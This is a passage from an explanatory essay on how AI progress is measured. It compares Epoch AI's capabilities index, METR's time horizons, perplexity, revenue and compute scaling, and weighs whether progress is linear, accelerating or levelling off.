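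The equation closely resembles Elo, with the benchmark as the model's opponent. For a single benchmark with α = 1 and D = 0, C is the logarithm of the odds of a right answer. The 2016 ImageNet winner would score ln(0.97 / 0.03) = 3.48, close to the 3.51 on Constantin's corrected scale. All three scales are basically logarithms of odds, so a straight line on any of them means exponential growth in the odds.

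The data don't determine the index's zero or its unit, because adding 10 to every C and D leaves C − D unchanged, and halving every C and D while doubling every α leaves α(C − D) unchanged. Ho and colleagues therefore set the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, to 0 and its slope to 1. On that scale, GPT-4 scored 1.60, GPT-4.5 scored 2.09 and GPT-5 scored 2.65. Epoch AI has since stretched and shifted the scale so that GPT-5 scores 150.

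GPT-5's score of 2.65 is 66% higher than GPT-4's 1.60, but this doesn't mean GPT-5 is 66% more capable, because the scale's zero is arbitrary. If Ho and colleagues had added 10 to every score, the difference would have been 9%. But the step from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 is 1.14 times the step from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, whatever zero and unit one chooses. Temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit work the same way, since 20° isn't twice as hot as 10°, but the rise from 10° to 20° equals the rise from 20° to 30°. So if the equation is right, it is meaningful to say that the ECI rises by equal amounts in equal times, but not that models have become twice as capable.

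The slope α explains why single benchmarks can give such different impressions of the same progress. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4:

| Expected result | WeirdML (α = 0.08) | ARC-AGI (α = 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Score at an ECI of 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Score at an ECI of 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Score at an ECI of 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | About 35 | About 13 |

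If the index rose by a steady amount every year, WeirdML scores would rise slowly for a long time, while ARC-AGI scores would stay low, rise sharply and then flatten. Someone who followed only ARC-AGI might think a breakthrough had happened and progress had then stalled.

A benchmark is also a poor measure near its maximum. *A benchmark is a sensor* uses a simple model of the index to estimate a system's ECI from its score on FrontierMath Tier 4. A score of 50% implies an ECI of 161.6 ± 0.75, while a score of 95% implies 176 ± 4. The logistic curve is about five times flatter at 95% than at 50%, so the same noise in the score produces about five times as much uncertainty in the index.

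On 4 November 2026 Epoch AI published a change in method by Emilia Álvarez and Alexander Barry, which Epoch AI's *Publications* describes as giving "better-justified uncertainty estimates". The index now uses a Bayesian model, which produces a range of plausible values for each C, D and α, with a probability for each value, instead of a single best value. A model's ECI is the average of its range, and Epoch AI reports it with a 90% interval. The interval makes it easier to see when two models are too close to separate. It doesn't show whether the units of the index are equal steps in capability, because it is calculated on the assumption that the equation is correct.

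The equation also assumes that one number can describe a model, which Ho and colleagues admit is false. Anthropic's models did better than the equation predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one involving images, while some of Google's did the opposite. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) fits four numbers per model instead. Models have passed every group of people in the comparison on the axis for scientific knowledge, but human experts are still ahead on the one for fluid intelligence. A single index combines such abilities, so its curve will bend if the mix of benchmarks shifts towards an ability that is improving faster than the rest.

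### Time horizons

METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do on their own, uses a scale with more familiar units. It times skilled people on a collection of tasks, mainly in software, and then gives the same tasks to models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human time, that it completes half the time. METR estimates this with the formula

success = σ(β(log h − log t))

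where t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's time horizon, and β determines how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the formula gives 50%. With natural logarithms, the odds of success are (h/t)^β. So if β is 1 and the horizon is two hours, a model has odds of 4 to 1 on a half-hour task, an 80% chance, and odds of 1 to 4 on an eight-hour task.

This has the same form as the equation for the ECI, with log h in place of C and log t in place of D. The important difference is that METR measures t with a clock instead of inferring task difficulty from the scores.

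A straight line in log h is exponential growth in h. Suppose that the base-2 logarithm of h, with h in hours, rises by 2 every year:

| Year | log₂ h | h |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 hour |
| 1 | 2 | 4 hours |
| 2 | 4 | 16 hours |
| 3 | 6 | 64 hours |

Adding 2 to the logarithm multiplies the horizon by 2², so equal steps in the second column are equal multiples in the third.

A chart of the ECI and a chart of time horizons can therefore look very different even when they show the same progress. Epoch AI describes the best ECI scores as rising linearly since September 2024, while people usually describe time horizons as growing exponentially. Ho and colleagues compared their capability scores (C) with METR's time horizons (h) and found that C predicted log h quite well, with an R² of 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect fit. Each additional unit of C multiplied the expected horizon by about 40.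 On this conversion, the 0.56-unit gain from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 corresponds to a roughly eightfold increase in horizon.

### The objection that capability has no scale

Lewis thinks that neither chart measures capability. Moving from a score to a claim about capability takes two inferences, one from the score to what the test measures, and another from that to what people care about. Both inferences can be fairly loose and still give the right ranking. If one student gets 6 out of 10 in a maths test and another gets 4, the first is probably better at maths. But it doesn't follow that the first is 50% better. That would require both inferences to be almost exact, so that equal differences in score always meant equal differences in mathematical ability.

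Football shows how the second link can fail. A stopwatch measures a player's speed exactly, and faster players are generally better, other things being equal. But a player who becomes 10% faster does not become 10% better at football, and there is no agreed unit for measuring how much he improves. Lewis suspects that most benchmarks relate to general capability in roughly this way.

Lewis points out that the distances between models on the ECI depend on the logistic function. If three models score 27%, 50% and 88% on a benchmark, the logistic function makes the second step twice as large as the first. If capability rose in proportion to the score, the second step would be only 1.65 times as large. There is little evidence for choosing one over the other, because Ho and colleagues found that a straight line cut off at 0% and 100% fitted the scores about as well as the logistic curve, with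 an R² of around 0.87 for each. Although Lewis concedes that the choice makes little difference to the overall picture, it means that the index's equal units come partly from an assumption.

Lewis is more worried that the benchmarks change along with the models. People design new benchmarks to distinguish between the models that exist at the time, and since 2024 many have tested mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, where reasoning models do best. Lewis calculates that benchmarks from 2024 onwards have about 1.5 times the average slope of older ones. If the newer tests match the strengths of the newer models more closely, the index could speed up without a matching change in general capability. METR's collection has a similar problem, because its shortest tasks come from a different set from most of the others. A bend in both curves in 2024 might therefore come from the tests. Lewis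 calls his evidence "far from conclusive", and he is right, since real acceleration alongside better benchmarks would produce much the same pattern.

Because the sets of tasks are joined, a model's time horizon can also fall when the model becomes more reliable. Claude Opus 4.6 failed some of METR's short tasks, and changing those failures to passes lowers its time horizon by about a quarter. Failures on short tasks make the fitted curve shallower. Without them, the curve is steeper and crosses 50% at a shorter task length. This suggests that a single slope doesn't fit both sets of tasks.

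Lewis gives Claude Opus 4.5 a time horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 one of 719. The gain of 426 minutes is larger than Opus 4.5's entire time horizon. He argues that if capability were proportional to the time horizon, this one update would be a greater advance than all earlier progress in AI, including the invention of computers, neural networks and language models. On a logarithmic scale, the update is about 1.3 doublings, whereas going from one minute to 293 takes more than eight.

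These figures are uncertain, because METR has few long tasks and Opus 4.6 was above the trend. At an 80% success rate instead of 50%, the update adds only 40% as much as all the progress before it. But the argument doesn't depend on one pair of models. In any quantity that doubles regularly, the latest doubling adds as much as all the growth before it. Reading time horizons as amounts of capability therefore implies that the last few months always added more than the previous decades.

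Lewis suggests that the exponential may come from how long people take to do the tasks. Studies of human test-takers generally find that the time a person needs grows exponentially as questions get harder. A child who moves from multiplication tables to university mathematics goes from problems that take seconds to problems that take weeks, but most people wouldn't say the child has become a hundred thousand times better at maths. If an AI system improved by steady steps of difficulty, its time horizon would grow exponentially for the same reason. This account fits METR's data, in which each doubling of the horizon goes with a gain of about six percentage points in the share of tasks that models complete.

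### The case for measuring in hours

A good defense of time horizons is that their scale has a true zero, so an eight-hour task is twice as long as a four-hour one. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* makes many of the same complaints about benchmarks, but exempts METR's horizons as a "natural" measure because they estimate a quantity in the real world. *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* similarly says that no ECI score corresponds to human performance or to general intelligence, whereas anyone can understand what it means for a model to complete half of the software tasks that take an expert two hours.

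Task length also matters in practice. Employers pay for labour by the hour, and a manager who can hand over a day's work has to check in less often than one who can hand over ten minutes' work. In these terms, Lewis's comparison between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 is not absurd, because the length of task that one could hand over with an even chance of success grew by more minutes in that update than in all the years before. It would still be absurd to treat those minutes as units of intelligence.

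The measured length of a task depends on who performs it. METR's own engineers did some tasks from METR's code about ten times as fast as the outside testers, so a "two-hour task" might take twelve minutes for someone who knows the code. This is a serious problem for judging whether a model can do a day's work, but less serious for the shape of the curve. If faster testers cut every time to a tenth, every horizon would also shrink to a tenth, and the doubling time would stay the same.

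Hours of task length are harder to translate into usefulness. According to Lewis, the horizons of leading models rose from about one hour to about five during 2025 and early 2026. Over the same period, METR's studies of software engineers went from finding that AI made them about 20% slower to finding, with many caveats, that it made them about 20% faster. Engineers didn't become five times as productive. METR warns that its tasks are tidier than most real work. So the time horizon is a true scale of task length for a certain kind of task, but only a rough guide to economic value.

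### Choosing a scale for a purpose

Lewis compares AI measurement today to the early days of thermometers. Mercury and alcohol don't expand in quite the same way as they warm, so thermometers that used them disagreed at temperatures between their shared calibration points. Physicists needed a theory of heat to settle what equal steps of temperature were. Nobody has a comparable theory of capability, and there may never be one, since capability might turn out to be many different things.

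Some talk of distance is still meaningful despite his objection, because people can often rank large gaps without a unit. Lewis gives the example of democracy, where the gap between the United States and North Korea is clearly larger than the gap between Iceland and the United States. One can also say, roughly, that models improved more between GPT-2 and GPT-4 than between two minor updates. Such rough rankings aren't enough to show whether progress is linear or accelerating, because that requires comparing many gaps of similar size.

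Whether progress appears to slow or accelerate depends on what the numbers are used for. Consider two hypothetical companies that used the winning ImageNet programs. The first paid people to correct every wrong label. Its workload fell by 94 corrections per thousand photographs between 2011 and 2012 but by only 37 between 2014 and 2016, so by its measure progress had slowed. The second left the program unattended and wanted it to run as long as possible without a mistake. The average run grew by about two photographs between 2011 and 2012 and by about 18 between 2014 and 2016, so by its measure progress had accelerated. Both companies would be right, so it would be pointless to ask which had measured the "real" rate.

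The claim that AI progress is linear therefore has a definite meaning only on a specified scale, and it matters only if there is a reason to care about equal steps on that scale. Equal steps in Elo matter to someone who wants to know who will win, and equal steps in time horizon matter to someone who wants to know how long a task a model can handle. The ECI is useful for ranking models tested on different benchmarks, but there is less reason to care about equal steps on it, because they correspond to nothing outside the benchmarks.

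Lewis thinks money is the least bad general measure because people already know why they care about it. But measuring a trend in a meaningful unit doesn't make it safe to extend. One reader of his post calculated that if Anthropic's revenue kept growing as it had, it would equal the rest of the world's output in about three years.

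## Whether progress is linear, accelerating or levelling off

Changing a chart's scale can curve a straight line or straighten a smooth curve, but it can't create a sharp corner. If the longest time horizon suddenly starts doubling twice as fast, the corner appears in the same month whether the chart uses hours or logarithms of hours. A claim that progress sped up suddenly in a given year therefore depends less on the scale than a claim that it has been speeding up gradually. Several measures seem to have a corner in 2024, although a corner can be hard to distinguish from a gentle bend in noisy data.

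### Eight curves and four measures

In April 2026 Epoch AI tested which kind of curve best predicts later results. It used four measures of capability:

- the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)
- the natural logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon
- an index of mathematical ability, which Epoch AI built from models' answers to individual questions in several benchmarks
- an index from WeirdML V2, where a model gets five attempts to submit working code and has no outside tools

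For each measure, Epoch AI tried eight curves, where y is the score and t is the time in years.

| Curve | Form | Rate of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | a + bt | Constant |
| Two separate lines | One for reasoning models, one for the rest | Can jump and change once |
| Line with at most one bend | The data decide whether and where it bends | Can change once |
| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c ln t) | Rises very slowly |
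| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Rises steadily |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)ᵖ, with p above 1 | Rises |
| Exponential | a + b·e^(ct) | Rises in proportion to itself |
| Hyperbola | a + b/(t₀ − t) | Becomes infinite at time t₀ |

METR's time horizons are logarithms here, so the straight line represents exponential growth in hours. An upward curve means the doubling time is shrinking.

A flexible curve can follow past results closely and still forecast badly, so Epoch AI judged the curves by their forecasts:

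1. Fit each curve to the early results only. For the ECI, these ran to June 2024.
2. Use it to predict the results of the next six months, and measure the error.
3. Add the next result, fit the curve again and make a new prediction.
4. Repeat this to the end of the data and average the errors.

A single straight line gave the best forecasts on WeirdML V2. On the other three measures, accelerating curves forecast better than a single line, but two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models, forecast best. Reasoning models started at a higher level and improved two to three times as fast as the others. The conclusion held when Epoch AI prepared the data in other ways, including one that prevents more frequent releases from looking like faster progress.

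Several of the other accelerating curves forecast almost as well as the two lines. The study therefore can't show whether progress sped up once and has been steady since, or is still getting faster. The two-line model also benefits from hindsight, because no reasoning models existed in June 2024 for a forecaster to fit a line to.

Epoch AI doubts that the result applies to everything AI systems do. The three measures on which progress sped up mostly cover programming and mathematics, where companies have concentrated their training because a computer can check the answers. Progress may not have sped up on tasks that are harder to check. WeirdML V2 might have missed the change because its tight limits differ from the conditions in recent training, or because it has only about a year of data from before reasoning models. The study also doesn't isolate the cause, because companies began to use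 more reinforcement learning, more compute for each answer and written chains of thought within a few months of each other.

### The index since 2023

Epoch AI later estimated that the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* still gave 14 points a year on 5 November 2026. The table shows some of the record-setting models, using data from 1 September. The scores of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 have no interval because the scale fixes them.

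| Release | Model | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 126.2 | 120.8 to 130.1 |
| February 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | 126.5 | 122.1 to 128.9 |
| June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 130.0 | Fixed |
| September 2024 | o1-mini, a reasoning model | 136.6 | 133.0 to 138.0 |
| February 2025 | GPT-4.5, best without reasoning | 137.6 | 134.9 to 139.4 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 150.0 | Fixed |
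| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 155.1 | 153.0 to 157.2 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 159.0 to 164.9 |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 |

Within the reasoning era, the series is close to a straight line. The record rose by 13.4 points in the 11 months from o1-mini to GPT-5 and by 12.5 in the next ten months, a rate of about 15 points a year in both periods. Ho and colleagues designed the index without assuming anything about how capability changes over time, so the method does not force the line to be straight. On this scale, progress sped up around 2024 and had not sped up again by June 2026.

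Reasoning models may not be the whole explanation, however. Among models without reasoning, the record rose by only 0.3 points in the year after GPT-4, then by 11.1 in the year after Claude 3 Opus, so the average of 6 points a year combines a flat year and a fast one. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI dated the change to April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models, and estimated that growth was 90% faster afterwards. It also estimated a smaller speed-up of 40% in METR's horizons, starting in October. But GPT-4's interval is more than nine points wide, so its score may be too high, which would make the year after it look flatter than it was.

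In spring 2026, Benjamin Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* asked whether a second acceleration had begun with Anthropic's Claude Mythos. Anthropic's version of the index suggested Mythos represented about six months of progress in two. An outside estimate put it at about 161 on Epoch AI's scale, close to the trend. One of Todd's readers pointed out that this estimate was converted from Anthropic's figures, so the two results don't come from independent tests. Todd thought the most likely explanation was chance or an unusually large training run. Claude Fable 5, released in June, scored only half a point above Epoch AI's trend line, though the line was fitted partly to that score.

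The following months show how easy it is to misread a short stretch of such a series. By 1 September the trend line had risen to about 165, nearly three points above the score of Claude Fable 5, which no model in that day's data had beaten. This could have looked like a slowdown. Epoch AI's page *GPT-5.2* now lists 173 as the best score of any model, a level the trend line does not reach until March 2027. That score is still within Epoch AI's 90% prediction interval for late November 2026, which extends to almost 175, so it need not mean that progress has accelerated. Epoch AI also re-estimates old scores, and has moved GPT-5.2 from 153.3 to 155, so a point or two of the rise may come from re-estimation.

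### METR's doubling times

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, gives a shorter doubling time for more recent periods:

| Models included | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | About 196 days | 3.6 times |
| From 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| From 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |

In the same table, GPT-4 has a horizon of 3.5 minutes, Claude 3.7 Sonnet one hour and GPT-5 just over three and a half hours. In March 2026 METR corrected its statistical model, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%; Claude Opus 4.5, for example, fell from 320 minutes to 293. The correction hardly changes the trend, because a 20% cut removes about a third of a doubling, and a horizon that doubles every 89 days doubles about eight times in two years. The UK AI Security Institute later estimated a longer doubling time of 4.2 months for the horizon at 80% success.

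The series then reached the limit of METR's tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026. METR reports only that Claude Mythos Preview's horizon is at least 16 hours, because it says it has too few tasks that long to measure higher values reliably. Todd expected Mythos to reach about 40 hours, although METR's longest task takes a person only 30.

Suppose a model attempts five tasks of about 20 hours each, and its odds of success on a task are its horizon divided by the task's length. If it completes four, its odds are 4 to 1 and its estimated horizon is 80 hours. If it completes three, its odds are 3 to 2 and the estimate falls to 30 hours. METR's calculation uses all the tasks, so a single failure matters less, but above 16 hours a few results still have a large effect. METR did not regard its June 2026 figures for GPT-5.6 Sol as robust either.

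The 80% horizon is easier to measure because it is much shorter. According to Todd, it was about one hour for Claude Opus 4.6, on or slightly below the trend. The same model's 50% horizon was slightly above the trend. So even before the tasks ran out, it was unclear whether METR's series was speeding up again.

### Whether the tests caused the bend

Lewis suspects that the ECI and METR's horizons may both bend upward in 2024 because the tests changed. The newer benchmarks in the ECI suit reasoning models better, and the resulting high scores can raise the newer models' estimated capability. WeirdML V2 has no bend, which is consistent with this explanation because it is a single benchmark, so its mix of subjects can't drift in the same way. The mathematics index does bend, but most of its benchmarks date from 2024 or later, so a change in tests could explain that too.

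METR's collection combines 66 small software tasks called SWAA, a varied set of longer tasks called HCAST, and RE-Bench, whose research problems take an expert about eight hours each. The leading models moved from the short tasks to the longer ones at about the time their curve bends.

Longer tasks can respond more sharply to the same improvement. Suppose that a short task is one step and a long task is 20 steps, all of which have to succeed:

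| Reliability on each step | Success on the short task | Success on the long task |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 99% | 82% |

A model that becomes steadily more reliable will improve slowly on the short tasks and quickly on the long ones. If METR's timings don't fully allow for this, the measured time horizon will grow faster where the short tasks give way to the long ones, even though the model's underlying progress is steady.

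A researcher could check whether a changing mix of tests explains the apparent acceleration by giving every model since 2023 the same test, with enough easy and hard questions of each type that no model scores near 0% or 100%. If the curve still bends in 2024, the changing mix didn't cause it. For METR's series, the researcher could leave out the SWAA tasks or add tasks of intermediate length. The bend should stay at the same date if the models really did start improving faster, but shift or disappear if it comes from the transition between SWAA and the longer tasks.

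Companies that lag behind the leaders offer another test. If the seam causes the bend, a company whose models reach the longer tasks a year after the leaders' models should see its curve bend a year later too, whether or not it has started training reasoning models. If the new training causes the bend, the curve should bend when that training starts, whatever level the company's models have reached.

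Some of the acceleration is almost certainly real. DeepSeek's experiment with reinforcement learning greatly raised a model's score on a single mathematics competition, and no change in the test can explain that. But this result, too, is in mathematics, so the tests may have exaggerated the acceleration or made a speed-up in a few subjects look general.

### The case for levelling off

*Large language models are not improving exponentially*, a post by the blogger splained, objects to exponential curves on charts of percentage scores. One such chart shows results on GDPval, a benchmark that compares AI work with that of human experts. Its curve doubled every 237 days and was due to pass 100% in April 2026. An S-shaped curve, which starts slowly, speeds up and then flattens, makes more sense for a score with a maximum. But the post then repeats Constantin's original mistake about ImageNet by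 treating the flattening as evidence that AI itself is improving more slowly.

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, make a stronger case because they use METR's horizons, which have no maximum. They fitted an S-curve to the 15 models that had set records in METR's data:

h = γ · σ(δ₁d + δ₂)

Here h is the time horizon, d is the model's release date and γ is the level at which the curve flattens. The best fit had its inflection point, where growth in hours per year is fastest, on 6 June 2025. METR had placed the inflection far in the future.

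Much of the difference comes from how one measures the error. METR fits its trend to the logarithm of the horizon, while Ge and colleagues minimised the squared error in the horizon itself. Suppose a curve misses both GPT-4's 3.5 minutes and GPT-5's 214 minutes by 10%. The errors are 0.35 and 21.4 minutes, so once squared, the miss on GPT-5 counts about 3,700 times as much. On a logarithmic scale, the two misses count the same. The newest models therefore largely determine the S-curve, and only three of the 15 models came out after the supposed inflection.

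Ge and colleagues report an average squared error of 27 for their S-curve and 340 for METR's exponential curve. They acknowledge that the comparison is unfair because METR's curve was not chosen to minimise that kind of error. The comparison is also in-sample, meaning they judged each curve on the same data they had used to fit it. Epoch AI's method avoids this by testing forecasts of later results, but with 15 models it leaves little data for the early fits.

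Later models soon contradicted the simple S-curve. Such a curve levels off at twice its height at the inflection. GPT-5 came out two months after the inflection with a horizon of 214 minutes, so the curve's ceiling could hardly be above seven hours. Claude Opus 4.6, released on 5 February 2026, the date on the preprint, had a horizon of about 12 hours. METR had changed its tasks in the meantime, but not enough to explain the gap.

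### Two S-curves multiplied

Ge and colleagues put more weight on a model with two parts. It separates the ability of the base model, which is the network before any training in reasoning, from what reasoning adds:

h = γ₁ · b(d) · (1 + γ₂ · r(d))

The base-model part, b, and the reasoning part, r, are both S-curves over time, and r counts as zero for a model without reasoning. The two parts multiply because reasoning is of little use without a good base model. For example, better base models might make the horizon ten times as long over several years and then stop improving, after which reasoning might make it ten times as long again. The horizon would seem to grow exponentially throughout, but it would then flatten unless a third source of improvement appeared.

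Ge and colleagues also prove that a product of evenly spaced S-curves rises until the last one passes its inflection point and then levels off. In the simplified version they use for the proof, the percentage growth rate falls from the beginning. This doesn't match METR's data, in which doubling times have shortened. The fitted version can match the data because reasoning starts to contribute partway through.

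The fit puts the inflection for base models in November 2024 and the inflection for reasoning on 6 June 2026. Its forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flattens. Ge and colleagues consider both this forecast and continued exponential growth plausible, and they do not present their work as a refutation of METR.

METR's tasks can't test the forecast directly because the horizons are now too long for them, but the ECI offers an indirect test. The reasoning part reaches half its final height at its inflection, so if the base part had almost levelled off by then, the horizon could at most roughly double after June 2026. But the best ECI score rose from 162.5 in June to 173. Using the relation Ho and colleagues found between the ECI and METR's horizons, that increase corresponds to a horizon about six times as long, or four times if two of the points come from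 re-estimated scores. The relation might not hold for horizons this long, but so far the evidence is against a plateau.

Ge and colleagues say their forecast depends on no new breakthrough as large as reasoning. OpenAI published figures that are relevant to this condition in the second half of November 2026.

### Perplexity

OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, tracks how well each base model predicts text that it did not train on. Since a base model learns by predicting the next token, this tests the very thing it was trained to do. If the text has N tokens and the model gave the i-th correct token a probability of pᵢ, then

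log-perplexity = −(1/N) · Σ ln pᵢ

Perplexity is e raised to the power of the model's average cross-entropy loss per token. A perplexity of 10 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between ten equally likely tokens, and a perplexity of 1 means it predicts every token with certainty. OpenAI measures perplexity on code from its internal codebase, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026).

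| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Average probability of the right token (geometric mean) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| Microsoft's MAI-2 Base | 0.819 | 2.27 | 44% |
| OpenAI model that began solving open problems in mathematics | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |
| Range where OpenAI expects further new abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | 50% to 51% |

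Microsoft's model is on the list because OpenAI let Microsoft use the same text. The blogger thezvi writes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the model's score is close to that of the base model for GPT-5.6 Sol.

The perplexity series has a very different shape from the ECI. As thezvi points out, perplexity changed little between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5.2 in December 2025, except for the larger GPT-4.5. Over the same period, the best ECI score rose by 29 points. In 2026 perplexity fell steeply, starting with GPT-5.3, while the ECI stayed near its existing trend line until at least June.

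OpenAI says that a chain of thought does not lower perplexity, although it makes models much more capable. The flat stretch therefore suggests that the gains of 2024 and 2025 came mostly from training after the base model was finished, at least at OpenAI. This agrees with Ge and colleagues' assumption that base models had levelled off. The steep fall in 2026 contradicts the other half of their forecast, because base models started to improve again just when they expected the gains from reasoning to run out. OpenAI attributes most of the fall to long-term investment in research and compute.

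Part of the chart's shape may come from how error is measured. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and thezvi reports a concern that the chart doesn't correct for this. If a model's average error is 0.91 per token on a passage of 1,000 tokens, its total error is 910. If the new tokenizer divides the same passage into 950 longer tokens, a model that predicts the passage equally well has the same total error, but its error per token is about 0.96. A better model could then look no better than the old one. This could have hidden some progress in 2024, but it can't explain the fall in 2026 unless the tokenizer changed again. Measuring error per byte of text would remove the problem.

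According to thezvi, the philosopher Toby Ord has also suggested that the shape is an artefact. Thezvi doubts this but notes that OpenAI has only a small amount of text for the test. Newer models may also have trained on more code that resembles OpenAI's.

Log-perplexity has an unknown minimum, since nobody can predict every token of a program from what came before. If that minimum is 0.6, going from 0.91 to 0.76 removes almost half of the avoidable error. If the minimum is 0.3, the same drop removes about a quarter. Pachocki expects progress to look slower as models approach the minimum, even though each small gain will matter more.

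Perplexity is also a weak measure of how useful or reliable a model is. Google DeepMind researchers object that a low score does not prove accuracy, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. As a measure of progress, perplexity is most useful alongside the ECI, because it can show which part of training is producing the gains.

### Revenue

Todd calls revenue his favourite benchmark because it is the hardest to game. It is easier to train a model for a test than to get customers to pay for a model that doesn't help them. He found that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, not counting Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024 and 4.7 times in 2025, and was growing at a rate of 8 times a year in the first months of 2026. Under steady exponential growth, the multiple would have been the same every year, so revenue was accelerating even on a logarithmic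 scale.

But the total can accelerate without any company growing faster. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three to four times a year and Anthropic's about ten times. Here is a simplified example with two companies, in billions of dollars:

| Year | Company growing 3 times a year | Company growing 10 times a year | Total | Growth of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 1 | 10 | |
| 1 | 27 | 10 | 37 | 3.7 times |
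| 2 | 81 | 100 | 181 | 4.9 times |
| 3 | 243 | 1,000 | 1,243 | 6.9 times |

Each company grows at a constant rate, but the faster one makes up more of the total every year. These multiples are close to the ones Todd found. He therefore thought it mattered whether Anthropic could keep up its pace once it was as large as OpenAI, because it would then have few customers left to win from its rival. Anthropic's revenue tripled in the first quarter of 2026, which is an annual rate of 81 times. Todd doubted this could last, because Anthropic would not be able to get enough compute.

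Revenue can also grow without better models, for example when more businesses learn to use the existing ones or a company builds a more convenient product around them. Customers often need months to adopt a new model, so a jump in revenue may reflect progress from the year before.

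## Computing power, AI research by AI and the case for fast progress

Revenue also pays for the next round of training, as Todd points out, so it partly determines how fast AI companies can add compute. According to Epoch AI, the compute used to train leading language models has risen about fivefold a year since 2020, which is exponential growth. Yet the best ECI scores since late 2024 have risen in nearly a straight line. Both can be true if each doubling of compute adds about the same number of points.

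### Exponential inputs and linear scores

Suppose a score S rises by b points every time compute C doubles:

S = a + b · log₂ C

If compute grows fivefold a year, it doubles about 2.32 times a year, because log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32. Starting from a score of S₀, the score after t years is

S = S₀ + 2.32 · b · t

This is a straight line in time, although each year's gain takes five times as much compute as the last.

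For example, Silver, Huang and colleagues ran AlphaGo on different numbers of graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most of a neural network's arithmetic, and gave it two seconds per move.

| GPUs | Elo rating | Points per doubling since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,181 | |
| 2 | 2,738 | 557 |
| 8 | 2,890 | 76 |
| 64 | 2,937 | 16 |
| 176 | 3,140 | 139 |
| 280 | 3,168 | 42 |

The second GPU made an enormous difference. From 2 to 280 GPUs, about seven doublings, the rating rose by 430 points. That is an average of about 60 points per doubling, though the gains were very uneven. By the Elo formula, 60 points multiply the odds of winning by about 1.4, so doubling the odds took roughly four times as many GPUs. All this hardware was used to look ahead during the game, not for training.

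For training, the best-known formula comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 language models of different sizes and found that the results fitted

L = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

- L is the model's average error per token on new text, the same quantity as log-perplexity.
- N is the number of weights, and D is the number of tokens in the training text.
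- E is the error that would remain however large N and D became. They estimated it at 1.69.
- A, B, α and β are constants, which they estimated at 406, 411, 0.34 and 0.28.

Training takes about 6 · N · D operations, so a model with ten times the weights and ten times the text needs a hundred times the compute. Their own model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion tokens of text. Scaling it up with the formula gives these predictions:

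| Compute | Error L | Avoidable error, L − E | −ln(L − E) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 1.94 | 0.25 | 1.40 |
| 100 times as much | 1.81 | 0.12 | 2.09 |
| 10,000 times as much | 1.75 | 0.06 | 2.77 |

Each hundredfold increase in computing power halves the avoidable error. Progress in the second column seems to be coming to a halt, but it is a straight line on the logarithmic scale that Constantin preferred for image recognition. If computing power grows fivefold a year, each hundredfold increase takes a little under three years. However, the formula predicts only how well a model will predict text, not which new tasks it will be able to do.

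### What a straight line costs

Epoch AI estimates that the cost of training a leading model grows by a factor of 3.5 a year, while the performance that a dollar buys in AI chips has grown by a factor of 1.49 a year since 2023. The product of these is about 5.2, close to the fivefold yearly growth in compute, so most of that growth comes from spending more money. If this trend continued, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost over $50 billion in five years.

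If spending stopped rising and only the chips improved, compute would double about 0.58 times a year instead of 2.32. A score that depended only on training compute would then keep rising, but at a quarter of its earlier rate. For such a score, the prediction that money will run out is a reason to expect slower progress rather than a plateau.

Funding has not run out yet. The combined revenue that Todd counted grew 4.7 times in 2025, faster than the cost of training. The supply of chips is a harder limit. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5 times a year, down from about six times in 2023. If the largest training run grows five times a year while the supply grows 2.5 times, the run's share of the supply doubles every year. At that rate, a run that used 1% of the world's AI chips would need all of them in under seven years.

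Companies can postpone this by training for longer. Electricity is another constraint. The largest data centres now draw nearly a gigawatt, enough for about a million American homes, and a site of that size takes about two years to build. Epoch AI still expects the trends to continue through 2030, so these limits give good reason to doubt a forecast for 2035 but much less reason to doubt one for 2027.

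### Constantin's forecast and better algorithms

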